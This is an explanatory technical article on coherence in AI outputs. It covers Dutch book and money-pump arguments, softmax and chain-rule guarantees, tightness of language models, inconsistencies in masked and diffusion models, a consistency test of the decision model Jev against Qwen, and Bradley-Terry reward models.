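# Coherence guaranteed by architecture versus coherence learned from data

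## What is coherence, and when is it built in rather than learned?

An AI system's answers or choices are coherent if a single probability distribution, or a single ranking of the options from best to worst, could have produced all of them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the 1920s and 1930s as a standard for human degrees of belief, and economists built much of their theory of choice on a similar standard for preferences. Coherence matters for AI because people and programs now ask one model many small questions and act on the answers together.

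An engineer can design a system's computation so that it cannot produce incoherent answers, or train the system on data and hope that its answers agree with each other. Both systems may look equally coherent in a test, but only the first is guaranteed to remain coherent on questions unlike any in the test or the training data.

### Probabilities that fit together

Probabilities obey three rules. Each lies between 0 and 1, an event that is certain has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Rain tomorrow and no rain tomorrow exclude each other, and one of them must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1. A forecasting system that outputs 0.7 for rain and 0.4 for no rain breaks these rules, because its probabilities add up to 1.1.

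Each of these numbers can be read as the price at which the system will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A bettor who sells the system both tickets collects 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor pays back 1 and keeps 0.10, whichever ticket that is. The stakes total 2, so the guaranteed profit is 0.05 per unit staked. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this one, made at the system's own prices, that loses the system money in every outcome.

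The betting is a device for exposing a contradiction and should not be taken too literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that an agent can refuse to bet, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that reversing the bets would give the incoherent agent a sure gain. But the contradiction causes harm even when nobody bets. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes software that routes support requests by asking a model separately for the probability that a request is a refund claim and the probability that it is anything else. The request goes to billing if the first probability is above a set threshold, and to first-line support if the second is. With a threshold of 0.5, answers of 0.6 and 0.6 send the request to both desks, while answers of 0.4 and 0.4 send it to neither.

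De Finetti proved in 1937 that, for any finite collection of events, no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities if and only if some single probability distribution yields all of them. It is easy to show that such a distribution rules out a Dutch book. Every bet at the stated prices has an average payoff of zero under it, so any combination of bets also averages zero and cannot have a positive payoff in every outcome.

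The other half of the argument uses geometry. We can write each possible outcome as a list with one entry per event, 1 if the event is true and 0 if it is false. The coherent set is all the lists of probabilities that some distribution could produce, which are the weighted averages of the outcome lists. For rain and no rain, the outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent set is the straight segment between them. The point (0.7, 0.4) lies off the segment. Whenever a point lies outside a set of this shape, some line (in higher dimensions, some flat surface) separates the two, and the coefficients in its equation are the stakes of a Dutch book.

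Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measurement. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the stake on it, negative for a bet against, and let Mᵢⱼ equal 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The incoherence of the list p is then

ℓ(p) = max over stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

The bettor chooses stakes that total at most 1, and the score is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome. A standard duality argument shows that the greatest guaranteed profit equals the distance from p to the coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. In the weather example, the nearest coherent pair is (0.65, 0.35). Each probability changes by 0.05, which equals the guaranteed profit per unit staked. Distance can also be measured in other ways, and *How to quantify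 the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which the nearest coherent list is unique.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next-day return would land in a band just below zero, 0.3833 for the band just above zero, and 0.8167 for the two bands together. The probabilities of the narrow bands add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who buys a third of a unit of each narrow band and sells a third of a unit of the wide one at these prices makes about 0.011 in every outcome.

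Computing that score doesn't require knowing how the stock moved. The true probabilities are coherent, so a list at distance 0.05 from the coherent set contains at least one answer that is off by 0.05 or more, though you can't tell from the score which one. The score also depends on the questions. Adding events can raise it but never lower it, so a list that scores zero on ten questions could score above zero with an eleventh.

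### Preferences that fit together

The central rule for preferences is transitivity, which requires that a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. The classic objection to violating it is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original offer back, is $60 poorer, and would pay to go through the same swaps again.

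A candidate who knew the whole sequence in advance would avoid the loss by stopping after the first swap. Gustafsson concedes this and repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the sequence if the candidate pays a small fee to keep the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and after a second refusal, the assistant post. With this order, foresight leads the candidate to pay the fee. At the last offer, the candidate would take the assistant post over the full professorship. The second offer is therefore really a choice between associate and assistant, and the candidate would take associate. So the first offer is a choice between the full professorship minus a fee and the associate post. The candidate pays the fee, though refusing all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

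De Finetti's theorem has a counterpart for preferences over a finite set of options. Strict preferences are complete if, for any two different options, the system prefers exactly one to the other. They are both complete and transitive if and only if one can give every option a different number, its utility, so that the system prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states a version that also allows ties.

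MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* proves that a utility function can represent transitive preferences by setting each option's utility to the number of options it is at least as good as. If A beats B, then by transitivity A also beats everything B beats, as well as B itself, so A's count is higher. The converse, that preferences based on utilities are transitive, needs almost no proof because "greater than" among numbers cannot form a cycle. With uncountably many options, the first direction needs a further assumption, such as continuity. The converse needs no further assumption, and it is the direction a designer uses.

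### Theorems as design recipes

A representation theorem shows that behaviour satisfies certain rules if and only if a single mathematical object, such as a probability distribution or a utility function, could have generated it. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using these theorems to examine models from outside, by collecting a model's answers and testing them against the rules. If the answers pass, no further test of the same answers can reject them as irrational.

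The same theorems, read in reverse, show how to build a coherent system. If the system computes the object internally and derives every answer from it, the answers obey the rules without being checked. For the weather, the system could store four numbers: 0.40 for rain with wind, 0.25 for rain without wind, 0.10 for dry and windy, and 0.25 for dry and calm. Adding the relevant numbers gives a probability of 0.65 for rain, 0.35 for no rain, 0.50 for wind, and 0.75 for rain or wind. Training can change the four numbers, but as long as they are non-negative and add up to 1, they never produce a Dutch book. This follows from the converse of the Dutch book theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955 and which says that prices obeying the probability rules admit no finite set of bets with a guaranteed loss. For preferences, the system only has to give each option one number and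 prefer the option with the higher number.

The guarantee holds only if every answer is computed from the four numbers. If a separate part of the network answers questions about wind without using them, the guarantee doesn't cover those answers. The four numbers also have to stay the same from one question to the next. If a system computes a new set for each question, every answer still comes from a distribution, but possibly a different one each time.

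Andrews observes that a model could have coherent probabilities and rational preferences and still fail to combine them when it chooses under uncertainty. The relevant theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, specifies which patterns of investment at varying prices are compatible with one set of beliefs and one utility function. A design that met this standard would store both the beliefs and the utility function, and would always choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

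### For every setting of the weights, or usually

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Its architecture is fixed and determines which quantities the network multiplies and adds, in what order, and what function it applies at the end. The adjustable numbers are called weights, and a large language model (a network that predicts text) has billions of them. Training changes the weights little by little to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match a collection of examples.

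The usual loss scores each example separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the standard language-model objective, which training maximizes, as the sum of log p(answer | question) over the question-and-answer pairs in the data. No term in that sum contains two questions, so a model that gives 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to no rain incurs no extra penalty because the two add up to more than 1. A model can still learn to be coherent, because the true probabilities are coherent and a model that matched them everywhere would be too. According to Pres and colleagues, this requires that the process behind the data have the right regularities, that the model be flexible enough, and that the examples cover enough cases.

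Coherence is built in, or guaranteed by construction, if the way the network computes its output makes it hold for every setting of the weights and every permitted input. One can prove this from the architecture before training starts. Learned coherence holds for the weights that training found, on most inputs like those in the training data, but fails for some other weights or inputs. The usual evidence for it is testing, which covers only the current weights and finitely many inputs.

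Architectural guarantees are common in some areas of machine learning. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) mentions networks whose output can only rise as an input rises, because the design restricts the signs of the weights and uses increasing functions between layers. "Every setting" then means every setting the restriction allows. A similar network whose output can only fall could take a rainfall threshold as its input and would never give "more than 20 mm" a higher probability than "more than 10 mm".

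The other common technique is to add a consistency penalty, which grows when answers to related questions disagree, to the training loss. However large the penalty, the resulting coherence is still learned rather than built in, because the penalty acts on the weights during training and is absent when the finished network runs. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about constraints in general. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), a penalty's effect depends on its size, the quality of the optimisation, and how much the training data cover.

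Guarantees also come with conditions. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a final layer that adjusts a network's output to satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. They prove that this works for any input, provided that the inequalities vary continuously with the input and that some output satisfies them all. They also show that an earlier projection method can produce outputs outside the permitted region when some of the constraints are linearly dependent. Their comparison of methods labels each guarantee "always", "asymptotic" or "no". Asymptotic methods correct the output in repeated steps and satisfy the constraints exactly only in the limit, so a designer who stops early has to state how closely the output satisfies them.

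### One output or several queries

A guarantee can also be limited to single outputs. Suppose the forecasting system ends in a layer that forces "yes" and "no" to sum to 1, as a softmax does. Asked whether it will rain, the system gives 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no. Asked in a separate session whether it will stay dry, it gives 0.4 for yes and 0.6 for no. Each output sums to 1, but the two "yes" answers sum to 1.1, which is the Dutch book described earlier. The layer doesn't guarantee agreement between sessions, which is called cross-query consistency. Kato explains that this can fail because the system evaluates each question separately, so nothing forces the answers to come from a single distribution.

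Coherence also applies to predictions made before and after an update. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent when its current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after seeing new data, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to that data. For example, a model might put the probability of rain on Saturday at 0.65 today. It gives tomorrow's barometer reading an equal chance of being high or low, and will move to 0.5 after a high reading or 0.9 after a low one. Those predictions average 0.70, which is 0.05 above today's. This gap permits a Dutch book, a set of bets over the two days that guarantees the model a loss. If the gap is D, measured in total variation (for a yes-or-no event, the difference between the two probabilities), a bettor can extract a sure loss of at most D/(1 + D) of the model's starting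 wealth, here a little under 5 per cent. Exact Bayesian conditioning, which revises one joint distribution by the rules of conditional probability, closes the gap by construction, but most models in use do not update that way.

Which answers a coherence guarantee covers depends largely on where it is built in. A guarantee in the output layer covers the numbers that pass through that layer together, usually the answer to one query. A stored model of the world, like the four weather numbers, covers all questions about the variables it contains, even across sessions, but no others. A designer can also leave the network unchanged and add a step that repairs its answers. This step, called projection, might take 0.7 and 0.4 and return the nearest coherent pair, 0.65 and 0.35. It covers only the list of answers it receives, so it would miss a question that arrives an hour later. Zhao and colleagues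 add that correcting a network only after training can reduce its performance, because the training didn't account for the correction.

### Coherence, accuracy and values

A coherent answer can still be false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 per cent. This forecaster is coherent on any set of events, since a distribution with all its weight on one outcome is still a distribution. Incoherent answers can also be calibrated, which is a kind of accuracy in which the stated probabilities match the frequencies. In an example adapted from Kato, it rains on half of all days. When asked "will it rain?", a system gives 1 on every day that turns out wet and 0 on every day that turns out dry. When asked "will it stay dry?", it always gives 0.5. Both answers are calibrated, the second because half of the days given 0.5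 are dry. Yet the two answers sum to 1.5 on wet days and 0.5 on dry ones, when coherence requires them to sum to 1.

Values can also be coherent and bad. A system that always preferred outcomes in which more people were injured would have perfectly transitive preferences. Andrews says the beliefs and utility function of a model that satisfies all the rules of expected utility "could be terrible". Building coherence into the architecture cannot prevent this, because a property that holds for every setting of the weights also holds for the random weights at the start of training, when the network has no information about the weather or anything else.

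## What does a softmax output guarantee, and where does the guarantee stop?

If the last step of a network is a softmax, its probabilities for rain, snow and dry weather sum to 1 even before training. The network computes a score for each option, which can be any real number, and the softmax turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Suppose the scores are 1 for rain, 0 for snow and −1 for dry weather. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 4.086. Dividing each exponential by this total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The results are positive because the exponential of any real number is positive, and they sum to 1 because each is a share of the same total. Training changes the scores but not the formula, so both properties hold for any setting of the weights, apart from small rounding errors.

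### From one token to a whole text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at every step it applies a softmax over its whole vocabulary, which includes a marker that ends the text. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes how a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, computes the scores that go into the softmax. The transformer turns the text so far into a list of numbers and stores another list of the same length for each token. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

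The chain rule of probability turns these steps into a probability for a complete text:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) × p(end | x₁ … xₙ).

If a model gives "Rain" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "today" 0.3 after "Rain", and the end marker 0.5 after "Rain today", then the complete text "Rain today" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03.

These products are consistent with each other because each step divides up exactly the probability that reaches it. For example, a text begins with "Rain today" with probability 0.06. Half of that goes to the text that stops there, and half to all the longer texts with the same beginning. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, proves by induction that the probabilities of all complete texts with a given beginning add up to the probability of that beginning, provided the model is certain to stop eventually.

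*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains the same guarantee by counting. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^L texts of length L, and a distribution over them has V^L − 1 free numbers, since the last probability follows from the others. A next-token model also has V^L − 1 free numbers. For two-word texts in which each word is "yes" or "no", there are three: the probability that the first word is "yes", and the probability that the second word is "yes" after each possible first word. Any three values between 0 and 1 define a distribution over the four texts, so the three can't contradict each other, even in an untrained network.

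### Texts that never end

The condition about stopping is needed because a model can assign some probability to texts that never end. Du and colleagues call a model tight if endless texts have a total probability of zero. In one of their examples, every text starts with the letter a. After an a, the model writes another a with probability 0.7, switches to b with probability 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it writes b forever. The probabilities sum to 1 at every step, but the finished texts have a total probability of only 0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 1/3.

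A softmax never gives the end marker a probability of exactly zero, but this doesn't make a model tight, meaning certain to stop eventually. Du and colleagues construct a small network that, if it reaches step t (counting from zero), stops there with probability 1/(eᵗ + 1). These probabilities start at 0.50, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05 and shrink so fast that the finished texts have a total probability of about 0.702. Stopping probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the model is certain to stop. In general, a model is tight if and only if the probability of stopping at a step, given that the text has reached it, is 1 at some step or adds up to infinity over all steps.

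Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight, meaning that the text it generates ends with probability 1. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors lie in a bounded region. Each layer is continuous, and its attention step takes weighted averages, so the last layer's output vectors also lie in a bounded region, however long the text is. Within that region, the probability of the end marker is always at least some ε greater than zero. The chance that a text is still going after n tokens is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

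The proof requires the input to be bounded, including the numbers that mark each token's position. According to *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), sinusoidal and rotary encodings, two standard ways of marking position, meet this condition, but some others do not. A network without any bound can also be tight if its internal numbers grow slowly enough. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that it is sufficient for the largest possible gap between the end marker's score and any other token's score to grow no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

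Du and colleagues also note that their proof doesn't cover output functions that can give a token a probability of exactly zero, which some designers use in place of the softmax, or the decoder, the procedure that picks tokens using the model's probabilities. In a tight version of the example with a and b, a decoder that always picks the most probable token writes a forever, because a always has probability 0.7. In practice, a maximum length forces every text to end.

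### One meaning, many wordings

The chain rule gives a distribution over strings of tokens, and many different strings can mean the same thing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, note that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they are the same answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question lists "computer" and "calculator", and a model gives 0.30 to "computer", 0.25 to "PC", 0.35 to "calculator" and 0.10 to everything else. The most probable listed answer is "calculator", although the two wordings of the other answer total 0.55. Rescaling the listed answers' probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.46 for "computer" and 0.54 for "calculator", which leaves "calculator" ahead.

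*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures how much probability the listed answers lose in this way. The loss for each listed answer is the total probability of all its wordings minus the probability of the listed one. In the example, the total loss is 0.25 if "calculator" has no synonyms. According to the paper, the loss can't change the model's choice if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the two most probable listed answers. Here the unlisted strings have 0.35 and the gap is 0.05, so the loss can change the choice, and in this example it does.

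Holtzman and colleagues propose adjusting each answer's score for how probable its wording is in that kind of task generally, so that rare wordings are less disadvantaged. But a softmax over tokens cannot add up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings, because nothing in the calculation identifies which strings mean the same thing.

### One distribution for each prompt

Neither a softmax nor the chain rule makes a model's answers to "Is the email spam?" and "Is the email not spam?" consistent, because the prompts are different texts and a distribution over texts can assign any probabilities to the answers that follow each one. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to both prompts is coherent if its probabilities are treated as bets on the next token, but incoherent if they are treated as bets on whether the email is spam. Putting both questions in one prompt lets the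 network use its first answer when it computes the second, but nothing forces the two answers to be consistent.

The probability that a model assigns to a sentence without a prompt can't be used as the probability that the sentence is true. Every text that begins "It will rain or snow" also begins "It will rain", so by the chain rule the longer beginning can't be more probable than the shorter one. But rain or snow is at least as probable as rain. Even a model with a perfectly coherent distribution over texts would therefore put these two claims in the wrong order, except in the rare case of a tie.

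Engineers usually ask the model a question instead, and either read the probability of "yes" as the next token or have the model write a number. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, observe that the two methods can disagree, so a language model has no single probability for an answer. When the model writes "0.7", the softmax guarantees only that the probabilities of the possible next tokens summed to 1 at each step. It doesn't guarantee that the model will write "0.3" when asked about the opposite event, so any coherence among written forecasts is learned.

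### Conditional probabilities that contradict each other

Contradictions can also arise between probabilities of tokens, if a network predicts in more than one direction. Consider a two-word phrase whose first word is "brown" or "white" and whose second word is "cats" or "dogs". Let A mean that the first word is "brown" and B that the second word is "cats". A network that fills in either word given the other might output

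- P(A | B) = 0.9 and P(A | not B) = 0.1
- P(B | A) = 0.6 and P(B | not A) = 0.4.

Each of these comes from a softmax over two words, so the alternatives have probabilities 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, and every pair sums to 1. Yet no distribution over the four phrases could produce all of them. To see why, divide the odds of A when B is true by the odds of A when B is false. For any joint distribution, this odds ratio equals

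P(A and B) × P(neither) / [P(A but not B) × P(B but not A)].

Swapping A and B leaves the expression unchanged, so the odds ratio calculated from the probabilities of B given A must equal the one calculated from the probabilities of A given B. The first pair of outputs gives 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81, but the second gives 1.5 ÷ (2/3) = 2.25. If the first three outputs were right, the fourth would have to be about 0.018 instead of 0.4.

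Masked language models are networks of this kind. They are trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. Young and colleagues show that such a model has more free numbers than a distribution over whole texts. Predicting one hidden token from all the others, in texts of L tokens with a vocabulary of V, takes L × (V^L − V^(L−1)) free numbers. For the two-word phrases, that is four, while a distribution has three.

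Contradictions are possible because there are too many free numbers, but their size has to be measured. Young and colleagues did this for RoBERTa, a masked model from 2019, using 7,431 sets of four word pairs such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", with each set placed in a real sentence. Each set has eight conditional probabilities, and the odds-ratio rule determines any one of them from the other seven. The model's value differed from the calculated one by about 0.8 on average on a natural-log scale, which means that one was typically more than twice the other. The researchers concede that their way of generating the sets was "somewhat unprincipled" and that other sets might give different results.

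They also found contradictions that affected answers. They gave multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark to UL2-20B, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, and varied which other words of the question they hid. On average, two ways of hiding words led to different answers 14 per cent of the time. Taking the answer with the highest probability under any of several ways often raised accuracy considerably. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) constructed joint distributions that nearly matched a masked model's predictions. The conditional probabilities of these distributions sometimes predicted hidden words better than the original model's, which suggests that the contradictions somewhat reduced the model's accuracy.

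A model that fills in blanks can make predictions that never contradict each other. *CONTESTS* (2024), which tests whether language models give a span of words the same probability regardless of the order in which they predict the words, describes a simple model that takes all its predictions from one table of word-sequence counts. Its predictions are always consistent because the table is a joint distribution. A neural network that calculates each prediction afresh has no such table to keep its predictions consistent.

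The same problem arises in diffusion language models, which start from a text of blanks and can fill them in any order. *CONTESTS* gives a two-word example of how much the order can change a text's probability. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 as the second word, and 0.9 as the first word once the second is "yes". Starting with the second word then produces "yes yes" with probability 0.81. If the model also gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, and 0.1 as the second word once the first is "yes", starting with the first word produces the same text with probability 0.01.

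Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, measures contradiction by the logarithm of the ratio between two such products. Kim proves that the order of filling never matters for a given group of blanks if and only if this measure is zero for every pair of blanks, every pair of words and every partly filled text that can arise during filling. A model that had learned the true conditional probabilities exactly would meet this condition. But Kim notes that flexible networks have "typically no architectural reason" for an exact match, so agreement between orders is learned coherence.

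A diffusion model still generates from a proper distribution once a designer fixes the rule for choosing which blanks to fill next. *DUEL* (2026) writes out that distribution as a sum over all the orders the rule allows, and a different rule can give a different distribution. Filling several blanks at once introduces error, because the model draws the words independently. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" both fit, it can write "New Angeles" even when its predictions for each blank are correct.

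Models that always read from left to right avoid these contradictions because they predict in only one direction, but they could have been trained in another. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove from the chain rule that a true distribution gives a text the same probability whatever order its tokens are predicted in. To test whether training finds the same distribution in each order, they trained 27 versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. The versions covered three sizes, three token orders (forward, backward and scrambled in a fixed way) and three random starting points.

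Luo and colleagues compared the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. On 9,413 held-out texts, the forward and backward models' perplexities had a correlation above 0.99, but the forward models did slightly better, by a margin that grew with model size. The scrambled models did much worse. They attribute the differences to the attention step, which gives more weight to tokens at certain distances. Each of the 27 models has a coherent distribution over texts by construction, so the differences don't make any single model incoherent. The results show that guaranteeing a coherent distribution doesn't determine which one training will find.

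### A test with linked questions

A designer can remove the problem of synonyms by having a model output decisions instead of text. TypeSafe AI, a company that came out of stealth in September 2026, built its model Jev this way. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that a user supplies a text or record and can ask three kinds of question about it. A yes/no question returns a probability, a choice question returns a distribution over the options the user lists, and a score question returns a position on a scale. Almeida (2026) says in the company's announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, that Jev has a new architecture and a training method called "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions".

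Li and colleagues tested whether Jev's answers to linked questions are consistent with one another. They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 of the items, the label describes whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other 60, it describes whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, no or inconclusive answer to a research question. For each label, the researchers asked Jev whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked which of the three labels applies, for a total of ten questions per item. Every question stated that exactly one label was correct, so the wording determined how the answers had to relate to one another.

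For comparison, they put the questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its extended reasoning switched off. They took its probabilities in two ways, from the next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and, for the plain and negated questions, from numbers the model wrote out. They rescaled both so that "yes" and "no" summed to 1 within each question. The 160 items gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. For each pair, the gap is the distance between 1 and the sum of the two "yes" probabilities.

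| Source of the probabilities | Mean gap | Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written numbers | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

Judged by its next-token probabilities, Qwen tended to reject both statements. For the label meaning that one sentence follows from the other, it gave the plain statement an average probability of 0.11 and the negated one only 0.42. In its written numbers, Qwen accepted both statements more often than it rejected both. Since the same model produced both sets of numbers, part of the incoherence comes from the method of reading its probabilities. Qwen's written numbers had gaps above 0.1 less often than Jev's did, but those gaps were much larger.

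Li and colleagues checked several other explanations for Jev's smaller gap. A system that gives probabilities near 0 or 1 has less room to be incoherent, so they looked at the 253 pairs in which Jev and Qwen's next-token method gave similar probabilities to the plain statement. The mean gap in those pairs was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. When they left out negative labels, which turn "not" into a double negative, the mean gaps were 0.057 and 0.385. Jev also gives slightly different answers when asked the same thing twice, but that variation would account for a gap of only about 0.013.

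Jev did worse on the three labels together. Its separate "yes" probabilities for them summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. That is an average of 0.380 per single-label statement, where coherence requires one third. This excess also explains most of Jev's negation gap, because it is counted once in a negation pair and three times in the sum over labels. Qwen's next-token probabilities for the three labels summed to only 0.71.

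The probabilities in Jev's answers to the choice question always summed to 1. The guarantee applies only within that answer. Jev's choice and yes/no probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average, and sending all ten questions in a single request left the negation gap at 0.064. A user who needs a distribution over three labels should therefore ask one choice question rather than combine three yes/no answers.

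The study is small and used one wording for each kind of question, so some of the gap may reflect sensitivity to wording in general. When the researchers worded the opposite of a label as "either of the other two" instead of "not", Jev's answer changed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation gap. Other language models, or Qwen with reasoning switched on, might do better than the version of Qwen they tested.

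*JevBench* (2026), a later benchmark, found similar problems in a wider group of decision models. The probability a model gave an option in a yes/no question matched the probability it gave that option in the choice question in only 8 per cent of tests, and no logical relation held in every model. Three models passed every test of one relation, which requires that adding or removing an option leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. A softmax guarantees this relation if the network scores each option independently, since the ratio of two probabilities is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ) and depends on no other score. It no longer guarantees the relation if the network reads the whole list before scoring.

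TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so outsiders can't check which relations its design enforces. Li and colleagues report that the company does not promise coherence between separately asked questions. Their results rule out a working constraint that makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, because the gap between the actual sum and 1 is about five times what random variation would produce. They can't determine whether Jev's advantage over Qwen comes from its architecture, its training or both.

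## What does a single reward score guarantee about preferences?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which should be higher for responses that people like more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those choices, and then train a language model to write responses that score highly. Because each response gets a single number, the reward model's preferences among responses to the same prompt can never form a cycle, however poorly it was trained.

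### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a scalar reward head, an output layer that gives each response one number. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two responses into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. A softmax over the two scores gives the same probability. Ernst Zermelo published the rule in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

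Each training example consists of a prompt, the response that someone preferred and the response that they rejected. The training loss for the example is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) still trains its reward models with this loss. If the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected one 0, the loss is 0.31, and if the scores are reversed, it is 1.31. Training changes the weights to raise the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The push is stronger when the model gave the rejected response a higher probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

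Suppose three responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model assigns a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73 to A being preferred to B, the same probability to B being preferred to C, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88 to A being preferred to C. These preferences are transitive, like preferences based on utilities, because if r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C). This holds whatever the model's weights are, as long as each response keeps the same score in every comparison.

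The Bradley-Terry model also fixes how strong the third preference is. The odds of A over B and of B over C are both 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.72, so the odds of A over C are 2.72 × 2.72, or about 7.39. Hamilton and colleagues call this multiplication rule the transitivity of odds. It is stricter than a transitive order. Probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60 for the same three pairs would still rank A above B above C, but no three scores can produce them under the Bradley-Terry model. The transitive order comes from having one score per response, while the multiplication rule comes from the logistic function. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the normal curve instead, so it preserves the transitive order without following the multiplication rule.

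### Three designs, from no guarantee to a full ranking

A developer could instead put both responses into one text and train a network to predict which one people prefer. This design can represent any pattern of preferences, but it doesn't guarantee that separate comparisons are consistent with each other. It doesn't even guarantee antisymmetry, which requires the probability of A over B and the probability of B over A to sum to 1. The network might prefer A with probability 0.7 when A comes first, and B with probability 0.6 when B comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer treats earlier and later text differently, so the order of the responses affects the result. Shuffling the order during training reduces the effect, but the paper reports that the output remains highly asymmetric.

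Running the network in both orders and averaging restores antisymmetry by construction. In the example, the probability of A is 0.7 in one order and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the other. The average is 0.55 for A, so B gets 0.45. Running both orders doubles the computation, and the averaged probabilities can still contain preference cycles.

Zhang and colleagues built a network that has antisymmetry without the second run. Their General Preference Model reads each response separately, as a scalar reward model does, but gives it a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds of preferring i to j are

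s(i over j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. Such a product is called skew-symmetric. Longer lists consist of several such pairs of numbers, and the model adds their contributions.

This formula allows cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each response's (a, b) is a point on a circle of radius 1, the log-odds equal the sine of the angle from i to j. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the log-odds are 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each response beats the next with probability 0.70. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers per response, the formula can reproduce any antisymmetric table of log-odds.

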